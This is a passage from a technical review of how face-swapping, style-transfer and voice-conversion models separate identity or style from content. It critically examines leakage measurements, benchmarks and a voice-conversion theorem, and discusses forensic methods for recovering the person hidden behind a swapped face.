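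Face-Adapter and DreamID-V leak less, but returning the content input unchanged would give jawlines closer to the correct ones. They move the jaw away from Anna's without moving it to Ben's. DreamID-V also shifts the whole head, which accounts for part of its distance. MYSTIQUE can fail in the same way. When Cheng and colleagues had it regenerate the whole image instead of only the face, its leak fell from 0.34 to 0.28, but its contour distance rose from 0.083 to 0.113.

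A positive leak is evidence against the second claim. If the jaw in the output follows the jaw in the content input while the identity input stays the same, the generator is receiving information about the old face from the content input. But a leak of 0 would not prove the claim, because a generator can receive information without using it, as the decoder effectively did in the earlier example with z = e + 0.001p. The benchmark also covers only jawlines, on rendered characters, with content inputs that face the camera with a neutral expression.

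### Whether less leakage costs expression

Cheng and colleagues trained several versions of MYSTIQUE with parts missing. In the next table, the expression error is how far apart the swap and the content input are in the emotions estimated by a network called EmoNet. The lighting score is the correlation between the blurred patterns of light and dark in the swap and the content input.

| Version | Jawline leak | Expression error | Lighting score | Contour distance |
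|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-shaped mask | 0.82 | 0.268 | 0.74 | 0.124 |
| Random block mask | 0.54 | 0.248 | 0.67 | 0.098 |
| All three strategies | 0.33 | 0.256 | 0.66 | 0.081 |
| All three, geometry branch only | 0.23 | 0.375 | 0.57 | 0.093 |
| All three, lighting stream, one pass | 0.60 | 0.248 | 0.87 | 0.095 |
| All three, lighting stream, two passes | 0.34 | 0.253 | 0.83 | 0.083 |

From the first row to the third, identity leakage falls by more than half and expression preservation gets no worse. The version with the face-shaped mask had less training than the others, so the strategies may not explain the whole improvement. The result is still hard to reconcile with a strict trade-off between removing identity and keeping expression.

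The geometry branch looks more like a trade-off. Used without the latent branch, it cuts the leak to 0.23 but raises the expression error from 0.256 to 0.375. The jawline also ends up further from the correct one, so the lower leak does not come with a better face shape.

The lighting stream has a similar problem because it has to extract the lighting from the old face. Adding this stream raises the lighting score from 0.66 to 0.87 but brings the leak back up to 0.60. MYSTIQUE therefore runs twice. The first pass leaves lighting out and produces a face with roughly the right shape. MYSTIQUE then warps the face in the content input to fit that shape and uses the warped picture as the lighting input for the second pass. This reduces the leak to 0.34 and keeps most of the gain in lighting.

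Perhaps the cleanest evidence of a trade-off comes from MYSTIQUE, a single trained model that lets a user turn up the influence of each stream without retraining. When Cheng and colleagues tripled the setting for expression, the expression error fell from 0.253 to 0.236, but the leak rose from 0.34 to 0.42 and the recognition score fell from 0.601 to 0.544. The expression stream evidently still carries some face shape, despite the measures to keep it out.

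However, these measurements have a flaw, which Cheng and colleagues document themselves. The measurements compare the swap with the content input, but a face that has changed correctly no longer looks like the content input. Two of the rendered characters with identical expressions have an average expression error of 0.263, and two characters in identical light have a lighting score of only 0.80. A perfect swap would therefore appear to preserve expression and lighting less well than a swap that barely changes the face.

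Scoring the rendered pairs against their correct answers, rather than against the content input, changes the ranking. MYSTIQUE rises from seventh of nine systems to first on one measure of head pose, but drops from second to fourth on EmoNet's measure of expression. Some of the trade-off in the WSC-swap results may also come from the choice of reference, because those pose and expression errors are measured against the content input too. The geometry branch's expression error of 0.375 is well above what a change of person produces, so that loss of expression is probably real.

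### Recognition scores against human judgement

The recognition score in the first table is the average cosine similarity, computed with an ArcFace network, between a swap and 24 other photographs of the new person. A real photograph of that person scores 0.677 and InSwapper scores 0.715, so by this measure InSwapper's swaps resemble the person more closely than a real photograph does. But when raters saw an InSwapper result beside MYSTIQUE's, they chose MYSTIQUE's as the better likeness in 98% of trials.

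Part of the explanation is that InSwapper has its own identity encoder of the same type as the scoring network. Cheng and colleagues compared the two on 141 photographs and found that their similarity scores correlated at 0.98, so InSwapper was in effect trained to do well on this measure. This doesn't explain everything, since InSwapper also beat MYSTIQUE, by 0.706 to 0.647, on a different recognition network called FaceNet, although it scored below a real photograph there.

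A recognition score can depend very little on face shape. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of MYSTIQUE without the three strategies, and its score rose from 0.470 to 0.599 as they increased the number of photographs of the new person from 1 to 24. Its contour distance barely changed, from 0.125 to 0.124, because it still drew the original person's jaw.

Human judgements of likeness are also imperfect, because they may partly reflect how realistic an image looks. Over the whole study, raters picked the same image for likeness and for realism 87% of the time. InSwapper works at a resolution of only 128 × 128 pixels, and raters also found MYSTIQUE's results more realistic in 98% of the trials comparing the two, so InSwapper may have lost on likeness partly because its images were blurry. Raters preferred GPT-Image, a commercial image model, to MYSTIQUE on likeness in 63% of trials, although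 GPT-Image has a leak of 0.75 and a recognition score of only 0.414. They found its images more realistic in 85% of trials.

The first of the four claims, that a swap is convincing, therefore depends heavily on what or who judges it. A recognition network would accept InSwapper's results most readily. The raters only chose the better of two pictures, so a system could win every trial without anyone mistaking its output for the real person.

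### Recovering people from a swapped face

Forensic researchers have reason to study leakage because, if a fraudster appears on a video call with someone else's face, whatever remains of the fraudster's own face could identify them. In any face swap, the overwritten person is the one in the content input (here, the fraudster), and the imposed person is the one whose face appears in the result.

In *IDRetracor*, Cheng, Ai and colleagues (2024) recover the original face from a swapped image. They point out that this would be impossible if the same swap turned different people into exactly the same picture. Their success therefore shows that swaps preserve some difference between the people whose faces they replace.

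Researchers put one actress's face on thousands of people with four face swappers and trained a network to reconstruct the original pictures. They then tested it on 1,301 people who were not in the training data. The swapped faces had an average ArcFace similarity of 0.11 to the people whose faces had been replaced, and a similarity search ranked the right person first in 5.5% of cases. After reconstruction, the similarity rose to 0.65 and the search succeeded in 85.7% of cases. The network was trained to raise ArcFace similarity, so this score is not an independent test, and InSwapper's score has the same problem. However, a second recognition network showed a similar gain, from 0.14 to 0.70. The method needs a new dataset and a new model for each person whose face is imposed.

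*FACETRACER* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also identifies the person whose face was replaced, but its network produces an identity vector to look up in a database, not a picture. On swaps from four systems, it ranked the right person first in 91.8% to 99.4% of cases without any photograph of the imposed person. An ordinary ArcFace network did so in less than 0.1%. FaceTracer still succeeded in at least 84.7% of cases after a second swap replaced the imposed face with a third person's.

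These numbers may partly reflect features that a face swapper is supposed to keep, such as hair, rather than a failure to remove identity. Zhang and colleagues mapped which parts of the picture their network relied on and found the hair, the shape of the face, the cheeks, the bridge of the nose and the forehead. If FaceTracer recognizes Anna by her hair, the swapper has worked as intended, and the result shows only that features counted as content can also identify people, as rhythm does in speech.

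*DFREC* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to separating the two possibilities. It reconstructs both the person whose face was imposed and the person whose face was overwritten. Recovering the imposed person is expected, since a successful swap looks like them, and the paper's scores are for the overwritten person. The system learns to divide the picture into the swapped region and its surroundings, then rebuilds the overwritten face from the surroundings with the help of features extracted from the swapped region.

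Yu and colleagues tested this on three kinds of swap made with MegaFS, a system built on StyleGAN. The swaps had a similarity of 0.23 to 0.32 to the people whose faces were replaced. Reconstruction from the surroundings alone raised this to between 0.46 and 0.55, and adding the features from the swapped region raised it to between 0.70 and 0.76. So the surroundings account for a large part of the recovery, but the swapped region seems to contain identity as well. The evidence is not conclusive, because the boundary between the regions is soft and learned, and similarity was measured with FaceNet, which DFREC also used in training.

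All three systems work from finished pictures. If everything from the content input has to pass through the content code, then recovering the overwritten person from the finished picture shows that the code contains information about them, and the second claim is false. But many swappers paste part of the original picture, such as the hair, back around the new face. The pasted pixels haven't passed through the encoder, so recovering the person from them doesn't show what the code contains.

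Zhang and colleagues tested an expression code directly, using EMOCA, a network that extracts a description of facial expression. They generated six faces with nearly the same expression, made 50 slightly different images of each, and trained a classifier to identify the person from the code. The classifier was over 99% accurate. But each person had only one expression, so it could have relied on small differences in expression between the six. A fair test would need many expressions per person, with the same range for everyone.

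None of these experiments tests the last two claims, about separate subspaces and one-vector edits. The recovery networks are deep and nonlinear, so their success shows that the information is present but not how the code arranges it. Cheng and colleagues at Netflix did try two linear operations on MYSTIQUE's identity code, which consists of 256 vectors. For four people, they moved in a straight line from the code for a set of earlier photographs to the code for a set of later ones, and the face aged gradually while the expression stayed much the same. Averaging worked less well. When they encoded 24 photographs of a person separately and averaged the codes, the recognition score was 0.477, compared with 0.467 from a single photograph and 0.601 from encoding all 24 together. The averaged vectors were also too short, and rescaling them recovered only about half of the difference.

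## Style as feature statistics in style transfer

Face-swapping networks learn where to represent identity, and researchers then have to find it. The first style transfer researchers instead wrote down a formula for style, computed it from a network not trained on style, and checked whether pictures with the right values looked right. We can therefore examine the formula directly to see what kind of separation it provides.

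### Gram matrices

*A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) uses VGG, a network trained to recognize objects in photographs. Each layer applies a set of filters to the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, or channel, which is a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each position. Let F_ik be the response of filter i at position k.

Gatys and colleagues take the responses in a fairly high layer as the content. Low layers preserve almost every pixel, while higher ones preserve the objects and their arrangement but lose fine detail. For the style, they use the Gram matrix of a layer:

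G_ij = Σ_k F_ik·F_jk

Each entry in the Gram matrix is the sum, over all positions in the image, of the product of two filters' responses. It is large when the two filters respond strongly in the same places, as filters for blue and for curved strokes might in a Van Gogh sky, but it does not depend on where those places are. If one filter's responses at three positions are 1, 3, 5 and another's are 0, 2, 4, the entry is 0 + 6 + 20 = 26. If the image is rearranged so that the responses become 5, 1, 3 and 4, 0, 2, the entry is still 26.

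To repaint a photograph, the method starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to reduce

α·(content difference) + β·(style difference).

The content difference is between the new picture's responses and the photograph's in one VGG layer, conv4_2. The style difference is between the new picture's Gram matrices and the painting's in five layers, from conv1_1 to conv5_1. VGG's weights stay fixed throughout.

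Gatys and colleagues say their key finding is that the representations of content and style are separable, meaning that each can be manipulated independently. But they also say that content and style "cannot be completely disentangled", because usually no picture matches both exactly. One reason is that VGG computes conv5_1 from conv4_2, so a picture that matched the photograph perfectly in conv4_2 would also have the photograph's Gram matrix in conv5_1, instead of the painting's. The content representation therefore contains some of the photograph's style. The swap can be convincing, as the first of the four claims requires, but the second claim, that nothing is left over, fails.

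### Adaptive instance normalization

Gatys's method takes about 14 seconds for a small picture. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, reduced this to about 0.02 seconds with simpler statistics, the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel. Their operation, AdaIN, takes a channel x from the content input and the same channel y from the style image (the identity input, in the terms used so far):

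AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y)·(x − μ(x))/σ(x) + μ(y)

Suppose a channel has the values 1, 3, 5 at three positions in the photograph, so its mean is 3. In the painting, the same channel has a mean of 10 and half the spread. AdaIN subtracts 3 to get −2, 0, 2, halves these to get −1, 0, 1, and adds 10 to get 9, 10, 11. The channel now has the painting's mean and spread, but its strongest response is still at the third position and its weakest at the first. Huang and Belongie trained a decoder to turn the altered channels back into a picture.

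Huang and Belongie explain AdaIN using the example of a channel that detects a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes produces a high average response in that channel. AdaIN gives the photograph's features the same average in that channel, while the photograph still determines where the responses are stronger or weaker.

### Why normalization helps

The middle of the formula, (x − μ(x))/σ(x), is called instance normalization. Ulyanov and colleagues had found that style-transfer networks worked much better with it than with batch normalization, which uses the mean and spread of a whole batch of pictures. They thought it helped by making the network insensitive to the photograph's contrast. Huang and Belongie suspected that it removed the photograph's own style.

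To find out, they trained networks with both kinds of normalization to apply a single style, using three versions of the training photographs:

- With the original photographs, instance normalization learned faster.
- With photographs adjusted to the same contrast, it kept its advantage, so contrast cannot be the whole explanation.
- With photographs that an existing style-transfer network had converted to one common style, the advantage became much smaller. Batch normalization on these pictures learned as fast as instance normalization on the originals.

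Instance normalization is evidently mostly unnecessary when all the pictures already share a style. The test is slightly circular, though, because the network that converted the photographs had learned to match Gatys's statistics. The experiment shows only that instance normalization helps by removing differences in feature statistics. We judge that these differences amount to style by looking at the pictures.

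An earlier network by Dumoulin and colleagues supports the same view. It could render images in 32 styles with the same filters, changing only the scale and shift of each channel.

### Style is not a single direction

Changing the style with AdaIN is not a one-vector edit, for the same reason that changing the identity in FaceShifter is not: the change depends on the content input. AdaIN adds

(σ(y)/σ(x) − 1)·(x − μ(x)) + μ(y) − μ(x).

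In the example, the change is +8, +7 and +6 at the three positions. If the painting had the same spread as the photograph, the change would be +7 at every position. For another photograph with that same spread but a channel mean of 6, it would be +4.

AdaIN comes closer to satisfying the third claim, about separate subspaces. Any channel is the sum of a flat map, which has the channel's mean at every position, and a remainder that averages zero. Flat maps and zero-average maps form separate subspaces, so AdaIN would satisfy the claim if style were only the means. But style also includes the spread, which multiplies the content pattern in the remainder, and the claim requires style and content to be added.

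Normalizing the channels doesn't remove all of the style either. It rescales and shifts each channel but leaves the correlations between channels unchanged, and Gram matrices depend on those correlations. AdaIN's normalized features therefore still contain some of the photograph's style, as Gatys defines it. Huang and Belongie suggest that matching correlations might improve the results.

AdaIN prevents one kind of leakage. When Huang and Belongie gave the decoder the style image's complete feature maps instead of its statistics, outlines of objects in the style image appeared in the output. Means and spreads cannot transfer outlines because they contain no positions, but they can still carry information about which objects are present. A painting full of windows produces a high average in any channel that detects windows, and AdaIN transfers that average just as it does the average of a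 channel that detects brushstrokes.

### MUNIT: a shared content code and a separate style code

AdaIN takes its statistics from VGG, but a network can also learn to produce them. *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced MUNIT, a successor to the image translator UNIT. UNIT gives corresponding pictures the same code, so it can't easily represent the many summer scenes that could correspond to one winter scene. MUNIT assumes a partly shared latent space, in which both domains share a space of content codes but each has its own space of style codes. A style code is a list of eight numbers, which a small network turns into a scale and a shift for each of the decoder's AdaIN channels.

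In training, MUNIT has to rebuild each picture from its own content and style codes. It also combines a winter picture's content code with eight random numbers that serve as a summer style code, decodes the result into a new picture, and encodes that picture again. This second encoding should recover both the content code and the eight numbers, and a discriminator checks that the new picture looks like a real summer scene. A decoder that ignored the eight numbers would fail, because they could not be recovered from its output. When MUNIT turned drawings of shoes into photographs, its outputs for the same drawing differed by 0.109 on average, compared with 0.011 for UNIT. Without the requirement to recover the style code, MUNIT's figure was 0.070.

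Like UNIT's losses, these would not penalize a model for exchanging open and shut mouths. This is the problem of identifiability, and ruling out such errors requires further assumptions.

MUNIT's content encoder uses instance normalization, and Huang and colleagues tested how this affects distances between VGG features. They compared pairs of photographs of the same place by day and by night with pairs of different places at the same time of day. The features were about equally far apart in both kinds of pair without normalization, but clearly closer in the same-place pairs once it was applied.

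Even so, MUNIT's two codes are far from independent. Liu and Thermos measured their distance correlation, which ranges from 0 for independent quantities to 1, and got 0.44 on street scenes. Without instance normalization it rose to 0.66. For comparison, they computed the same measure from the true factors behind artificial pictures of teapots. They got 0.17 when style meant colour and content meant the teapot's outline, which are independent in those pictures, and 0.53 when they deliberately included the viewing angle in the style. The street-scene result of 0.44 is closer to the second figure, though comparisons between such different datasets are rough, and content and style may be correlated in the street scenes themselves.

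### Separating style in an embedding

Current style-transfer systems mostly use diffusion models. IP-Adapter, a common add-on, gives the model an embedding of the style image, usually from CLIP, along with a text prompt describing what to draw. The embedding captures what the style image shows as well as how it looks, so a user who asks for a teapot in the style of a painting of a church may get a teapot with a steeple. The steeple leaks from the style image, which is the identity input, whereas in face swapping Anna's jaw leaked from the content input.

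Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStyle*, tested this with 24 style images and ten prompts about unrelated subjects. They counted an output as leaking if its CLIP similarity to the style image's subject was higher than to the prompt's. By this measure, every IP-Adapter output leaked.

An obvious remedy is to subtract the content. *InstantStyle* (2024) describes the style image's content in words, encodes the description with CLIP's text encoder and subtracts the result from the image's embedding. *SCAdapter*, by Trinh, Doi and Osanai (2025), learns what to subtract. They generated versions of 10,000 pictures in 15 styles and averaged the embeddings of the versions of each picture, so that the differences in style would tend to cancel. They used these averages to train a content extractor C, and defined the style of an image I as

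S(I) = CLIP(I) − C(I).

CLIP(I) is then the sum of a content part and a style part by definition, whatever C contains. If C always returned zero, the equation would still hold and S would contain everything, so the equation is no evidence of separation. Trinh and colleagues tested S by checking whether 900 images in 12 styles formed groups by style. The silhouette score was 0.171, on a scale where 1 means tight, well-separated groups and 0 means overlapping ones. This was the best of the four methods they compared, but it is low. They argue that testing S is enough because S is whatever C leaves over, so if S is good, C must be too. That doesn't follow, since S could group images by style while C still contained style.

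Le, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, make the additive assumption explicit. They model the embedding of a picture with content c and style s as

z = μ + a_c + b_s + ε,

where μ is the average embedding, a_c depends only on the content, b_s depends only on the style, and ε is whatever the other terms miss. Without ε, and with no direction shared between the a's and the b's, this would be the third claim. Le and colleagues fitted the model to pictures of 350 contents, each in ten of 100 styles chosen at random. They kept the 128 main directions in which the content terms vary. They then removed those directions from the style terms and kept the eight main directions of what remained. The two subspaces are at right angles because the procedure makes them so, which tells us nothing about how CLIP arranges content and style.

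Removing the 128 content directions from an embedding lowered the success rate of searches for pictures with the same content from about 41% to 9%. Some information about content remained in the embedding, since guessing among 350 contents would succeed much less than 9% of the time. The success rate of searches for pictures in the same style rose from 9% to 21%.

TRACE takes a picture as its content input, and its leakage score measures how far the output has moved from that picture towards the style image, using features of greyscale versions. A score of 0 means no movement and 100 means all the way. Le and colleagues varied how much of the unwanted component they removed from each embedding:

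| Share removed | Style similarity | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 34.1 |
| 60% | 34.9 | 21.6 |
| All | 26.8 | 17.6 |

Leakage falls by about half, and so does style similarity. They chose 60% as a compromise.

Le and colleagues also fitted the model without one family of styles, then used TRACE on that family. Style similarity and leakage barely changed, which they take as evidence that the directions are reusable. But TRACE cleans the style image with only the content directions, which should hardly depend on which styles were in the data.

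### CLeaR and the leakage-degradation dilemma

In *CLeaR*, Zhou and Chen (September 2026) call this trade-off the leakage-degradation dilemma. Methods that suppress the style image's content more strongly tend to lose some of its style, while preserving more style tends to let content back in. Their system is designed to avoid the dilemma in three steps.

The first step separates style from content. A language model describes what the style image shows, and a diffusion model draws a new picture from the description. Let f be an encoder's embedding of the style image and f_c its embedding of the new picture. CLeaR subtracts one from the other to get d = f − f_c, and then removes whatever part of d still points along f_c:

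f_s = d − (d·f_c/‖f_c‖²)·f_c

Substituting f − f_c for d gives

f_s = f − f_c − (f·f_c/‖f_c‖² − 1)·f_c = f − (f·f_c/‖f_c‖²)·f_c.

Subtracting f_c does not affect the result, because the projection removes the component along f_c anyway. For example, if f = (3, 4) and f_c = (2, 0), subtracting gives (1, 4) and projecting then gives (0, 4), the same result as projecting f directly. CLeaR's separation step therefore removes exactly one direction from each encoder's embedding.

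CLeaR uses only one direction, but chooses it separately for each image, whereas TRACE uses the same 128 for every image. CLeaR's direction can also include style, because the image used to compute f_c has a style of its own, and features common to all images, because CLeaR doesn't subtract an average embedding first. Any content that doesn't lie along f_c remains in the embedding.

The second step combines five encoders: CLIP, a version of CLIP trained to recognize style (CSD), DINO, VGG and Inception. Their embeddings are not directly comparable, so CLeaR starts from random noise, much as Gatys and colleagues did, and adjusts the pixels until the image's five embeddings are close to their targets f_s. This image is the "style anchor", for example a field of starry brushstrokes without the trees, hills and church. In the third step, IP-Adapter passes the anchor to a diffusion model, and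 CLeaR corrects the last tenth of the denoising steps to move the output's embeddings closer to the same targets.

Zhou and Chen compared CLeaR with eight other systems on StyleBench, using 40 prompts and one image for each of 73 styles. The table shows six of the eight. CLeaR uses CSD and DINO among its encoders, but not SigLIP. In the last column, the language model GPT-5.5 rates leakage from 1 to 5, where higher means less leakage.

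| System | Style (CSD) | Leakage (DINO) | Style (SigLIP) | Leakage (SigLIP) | GPT-5.5 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Distillation | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.669 | 0.588 | 1.68 |
| StyleShot | 0.505 | 0.172 | 0.612 | 0.534 | 3.41 |
| InstantStyle | 0.492 | 0.263 | 0.609 | 0.529 | 2.47 |
| CSGO | 0.438 | 0.168 | 0.592 | 0.539 | 3.27 |
| MaskST | 0.416 | 0.197 | 0.588 | 0.521 | 3.08 |
| StyleAligned | 0.206 | 0.177 | 0.544 | 0.531 | 3.58 |
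| CLeaR | 0.682 | 0.066 | 0.754 | 0.527 | 3.92 |

By the first two measures, CLeaR has the most style and the least leakage, by a wide margin. But it steers its outputs towards targets orthogonal to f_c, so it comes close to optimizing directly for low DINO similarity to the unwanted content. InSwapper's recognition score had the same problem. When leakage is measured with SigLIP instead, MaskST does slightly better, though CLeaR keeps its advantage in style.

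Zhou and Chen conclude that their improvements generalize to encoders CLeaR didn't use. That seems right for style. For leakage, the better evidence is that two language models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, both rated CLeaR best.

### Weak methods or real correlation?

Crude methods certainly cause part of this dilemma, though style and content may also really be correlated. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of removing content from the style image's embedding, using a test with unrelated prompts. The unmodified embedding gave a style similarity of 0.485 and leakage in 27.9% of outputs. Removing the whole content subspace cut leakage to 0.8% but lowered style similarity to 0.445. Their full method, SafeStyle, removes only content directions outside the style subspace and also limits how strongly the style image can affect the output. It reached a style similarity of 0.474 with the same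 0.8% leakage, so most of the style loss from removing the whole subspace was avoidable.

Yang and colleagues also report that the style and content subspaces overlap, and conclude that they are not "orthogonally separable". A nonzero overlap is weak evidence for this by itself. On their measure, which runs from 0 to 1, even two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 1,000-dimensional space would have an average overlap of 0.01.

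More importantly, separate subspaces don't have to be at right angles. Suppose the content direction is (1, 0), the style direction is (0.6, 0.8), and an embedding contains two units of content and one of style, which makes (2.6, 0.8). Projecting out the content direction leaves (0, 0.8), so part of the style has gone too. But if we know both directions, we can solve for the two amounts, subtract exactly two units of content and recover the style (0.6, 0.8) in full. TRACE and CLeaR both use the first approach. The second has its own difficulty, since small errors in the embedding cause large errors in the answer when the directions are nearly parallel. (Projection is also a standard way to erase identity from a code, with the same side effect on anything not at right angles to it.)

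TRACE's results suggest that correlation between content and style in the training data isn't the main cause of the trade-off either. Le and colleagues paired contents with styles at random, so the two were close to independent in the data used to derive the subspaces, but the trade-off still appeared.

The measurements probably exaggerate the dilemma as well. In Yang and colleagues' test, IP-Adapter had the highest style similarity of the ten systems (0.518), which they attribute to copying the reference. If copying a church from the reference raises the style score, removing the church lowers it, even when all of the brushwork survives. Some of TRACE's apparent loss of style may therefore come from correctly removing content.

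There is also some evidence of a real connection between style and content. In Zhou and Chen's results by style, CLeaR's combined score for suppressing leakage, from 0 to 1, was 0.92 for Impressionism but only 0.27 for Baroque, 0.19 for Rococo and 0.02 for Classicism. They point out that the last three are associated with religious, mythological or historical subjects, whose figures and symbols are hard to list in a description. This explanation is plausible, but each score comes from a single style image, and Pointillism, which is defined by its dots rather than its subjects, scored only 0.14.

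I think the dilemma is mostly a problem of methods and measurements for styles that consist of colour and brushwork, but partly real for styles that include typical subjects. A single image isn't enough to separate such a style from its content. If the only example is a saint with a gold halo, the halo could belong to either. In CLeaR, the separation depends on the description of the image. When Zhou and Chen deleted "tree" from the description of a painting, the tree reappeared in the style anchor, while the church steeple stayed out.

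## Bottlenecks in voice conversion and what still gets through

TRACE and CLeaR subtract unwanted information from a code after an encoder has computed it. A bottleneck is meant to keep that information out by making the content code so small or coarse that it can hold the words in a recording but not the speaker's voice. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *AUTOVC*, built a voice converter on this idea alone and offered a theorem to explain why it should work.

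### How AutoVC works

AutoVC works with spectrograms, which are grids showing how strong each frequency in a sound is at each moment. Its spectrograms have 80 frequency bands and 62.5 frames per second. It consists of three networks:

- The speaker encoder E_s turns recordings of a person into an embedding of 256 numbers. Qian and colleagues trained it beforehand on 3,549 speakers, so that recordings of one person get similar embeddings and recordings of different people do not.
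- The content encoder E_c receives a spectrogram along with the embedding of the person speaking. For every 32 frames, or about half a second, it outputs 64 numbers. Those frames contain 80 × 32 = 2,560 numbers, so the code is 40 times smaller.
- The decoder D repeats the code to restore its original length, attaches a speaker embedding to every frame and produces a new spectrogram. A further network turns this into sound.

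Suppose x and x′ are two recordings of Anna. AutoVC reconstructs the first as x̂ = D(E_c(x), E_s(x′)), and training minimizes

L = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·‖E_c(x) − E_c(x̂)‖₁.

The second term penalizes differences between the content codes of the reconstruction and the original. To give Anna's words Ben's voice, AutoVC computes D(E_c(x), E_s(y)), where y is a recording of Ben.

This is self-reconstruction, which rewards a face swapper for copying from the content input. In AutoVC, the bottleneck should prevent such copying by limiting how much information the content encoder can pass on. The decoder already gets Anna's voice from the speaker embedding, so reconstruction is best when the encoder uses its limited capacity for whatever the embedding lacks. That includes the words, but also the rhythm and melody of the sentence. Qian and colleagues count rhythm and melody as content, so AutoVC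 is not supposed to remove them.

### Too wide, too narrow and just right

If the code is too wide, the encoder can pass on nearly everything, including the voice. If it is too narrow, some of the words are lost as well. In between, Qian and colleagues argue, there is a width at which the voice no longer fits but the content still does. They tested this by training a classifier to tell from the content code which of 40 speakers was talking:

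| Version | Code numbers per frame | Reconstruction error | Speaker identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.25 | 34.6 | 7.5% |
| Normal | 2 | 8.59 | 12.0% |
| Wide | 64 | 3.85 | 70.5% |

The wide version also lacks the second term of the loss. The normal version is a good compromise. An earlier converter by Chou and colleagues used adversarial training to remove the speaker's identity from its code, but a similar classifier still identified the speaker in 45.1% of recordings from 20 speakers, compared with 14.2% for AutoVC on the same speakers.

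But no width in the table removes the speaker's identity while keeping the content. Guessing among 40 speakers would succeed 2.5% of the time. The speaker can still be identified from the normal code nearly five times as often as that, and three times as often from the narrow code, which has already lost much of the content.

One bottleneck width is also unlikely to suit every recording. AutoVC encodes each half second in 64 numbers, whether it contains three quick syllables or one drawn-out vowel. A code just large enough for the syllables has spare room during the vowel. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *DeID-VC*, make the same point about datasets, speakers and utterances. When they trained AutoVC on a different collection of recordings, its conversions were noticeably harder to understand than its reconstructions. They suspect that the decoder had learned to take part of the voice from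 the content code, which harms conversion because the code and the speaker embedding then come from different people.

To fix this, they included converted recordings in the training. Each converted recording had to have the same content code as the original and the same speaker embedding as the new speaker. For speakers who were not in the training data, this reduced the word error rate, the share of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong, from 48.4% to 39.9%. When only the content codes had to match, the rate fell further, to 35.2%.

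### AutoVC's theorem

The theorem describes speech as a random process. Nature picks a speaker U and some content Z, and then a recording X of T frames whose distribution depends on both. Qian and colleagues assume that:

1. All recordings of one speaker have the same speaker embedding.
2. Different speakers have different embeddings.
3. Speech is a stationary, ergodic Markov process of order τ with a bounded second moment and finitely many possible values. Roughly, each frame depends only on the τ frames before it, and a long enough recording reveals all the statistics of the process.
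4. The content code has n = ⌊n* + T^(2/3)⌋ numbers, where n* is the length of the best possible code for the recording when the speaker is known.
5. Every speaker's speech contains the same amount of information, so H(X | U = u) is the same for all u.
6. Each number in the code can hold only a limited amount of information.

The theorem then states that for each T there are an encoder and a decoder for which, as T grows, the loss L goes to zero and so does

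(1/T)·KL(converted speech ‖ real speech by the new speaker with the same content).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. So for long recordings, the conversion should be almost as good as a real recording of Ben saying what Anna said.

Some of the assumptions are unrealistic. Fast talkers probably produce more information per second than slow ones, and nobody knows n* for real speech. The theorem also guarantees only that a good encoder and decoder exist. Training may find a different pair with an equally low loss.

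The proof has a more serious problem. Its main lemma is that the code's information about the speaker, divided by the number of frames, goes to zero as the recording gets longer. But picking out one person among eight billion takes only 33 bits, however long the recording is, so a code that contained the speaker's name would also satisfy the lemma.

The next step in the proof is that, for given content, the code has nearly the same distribution whoever is speaking. This doesn't follow from the lemma, even if the code contains no information about the speaker. A converter could still swap two words whenever the speaker changes, just as the earlier face swapper exchanged open and shut mouths. Good encoders may well exist, but the proof doesn't establish that they do.

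The sixth assumption comes from a note at the end of the proof, where Qian and colleagues write that the second term of the loss helps by keeping the numbers in the code within a limited range. But as the code z = e + 0.001p showed, we also have to limit the numbers' precision.

### Quantized codes

Vector quantization limits how much information each encoder vector can carry. The network replaces each vector with the nearest one in a codebook, a fixed list of K vectors, so each carries at most log₂ K bits. *Reimagining Speech* (Bargum, Serafin and Erkut, 2023), a review of 123 studies, describes this as a popular way to constrain a converter's code.

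TVTSyn, a converter for live speech (Quamer, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), compresses each 20-millisecond frame to eight numbers and then picks one of 4,096 codebook entries. That limits the code to 12 bits per frame, or 600 bits per second. The limit is strict, but it can't exclude identity by itself, since 12 bits are enough to pick out one person among 4,096. Any code large enough for a sentence has room for the speaker's identity, so quantization also depends on training to fill the available space with words.

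Liu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Voice Conversion with Diffusion Transformers*, observes that bottlenecks and quantized codes reduce leakage of the original voice but also discard details of the content, which makes more words unintelligible.

### Training on perturbed audio

Another approach is to distort the voice before the recording reaches the content encoder. *End-to-End Voice Conversion with Information Perturbation* (2022) describes shifting the formants (the vocal tract resonances that give a voice much of its character), randomizing the pitch, and randomly strengthening some frequencies while weakening others. If the training target is still the undistorted recording, the voice in the content input becomes a misleading cue, like the distorted face outlines in MYSTIQUE's training.

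A more thorough distortion is to run the recording through an existing voice converter, as Liu does. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PseudoVC*, compared this with simpler distortions while keeping the rest of the system the same:

| What the content encoder receives in training | Word error rate | Similarity to the new speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 7.1% | 0.736 |
| Recording with warped frequencies | 6.5% | 0.758 |
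| Recording with changed formants, pitch and frequency balance | 6.7% | 0.765 |
| Recording with a vertically resized spectrogram | 6.7% | 0.751 |
| Recording converted to another voice | 6.4–6.7% | 0.776–0.780 |

The word error rate for the unconverted recordings was 3.3%. Every distortion improved both measures, so perturbation apparently avoids the trade-off that Liu describes. However, all these versions also contain a bottleneck, and the differences in word errors are small. Cao and colleagues attribute the advantage of converted speech to its more natural and varied voices.

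However, these scores measure the output, which can improve even if the content code contains just as much information about the speaker's identity. *SelfVC* (2023), for example, leaves some of the speaker's identity in its content codes. It keeps both encoders frozen while a synthesizer learns to reconstruct speech from the codes of altered recordings, including SelfVC's own conversions. Training therefore leaves the content code of any given recording unchanged and only teaches the synthesizer to rely less on the identity information in it. This can make a swap more convincing, but it does not support the claim that the code contains no identity information.

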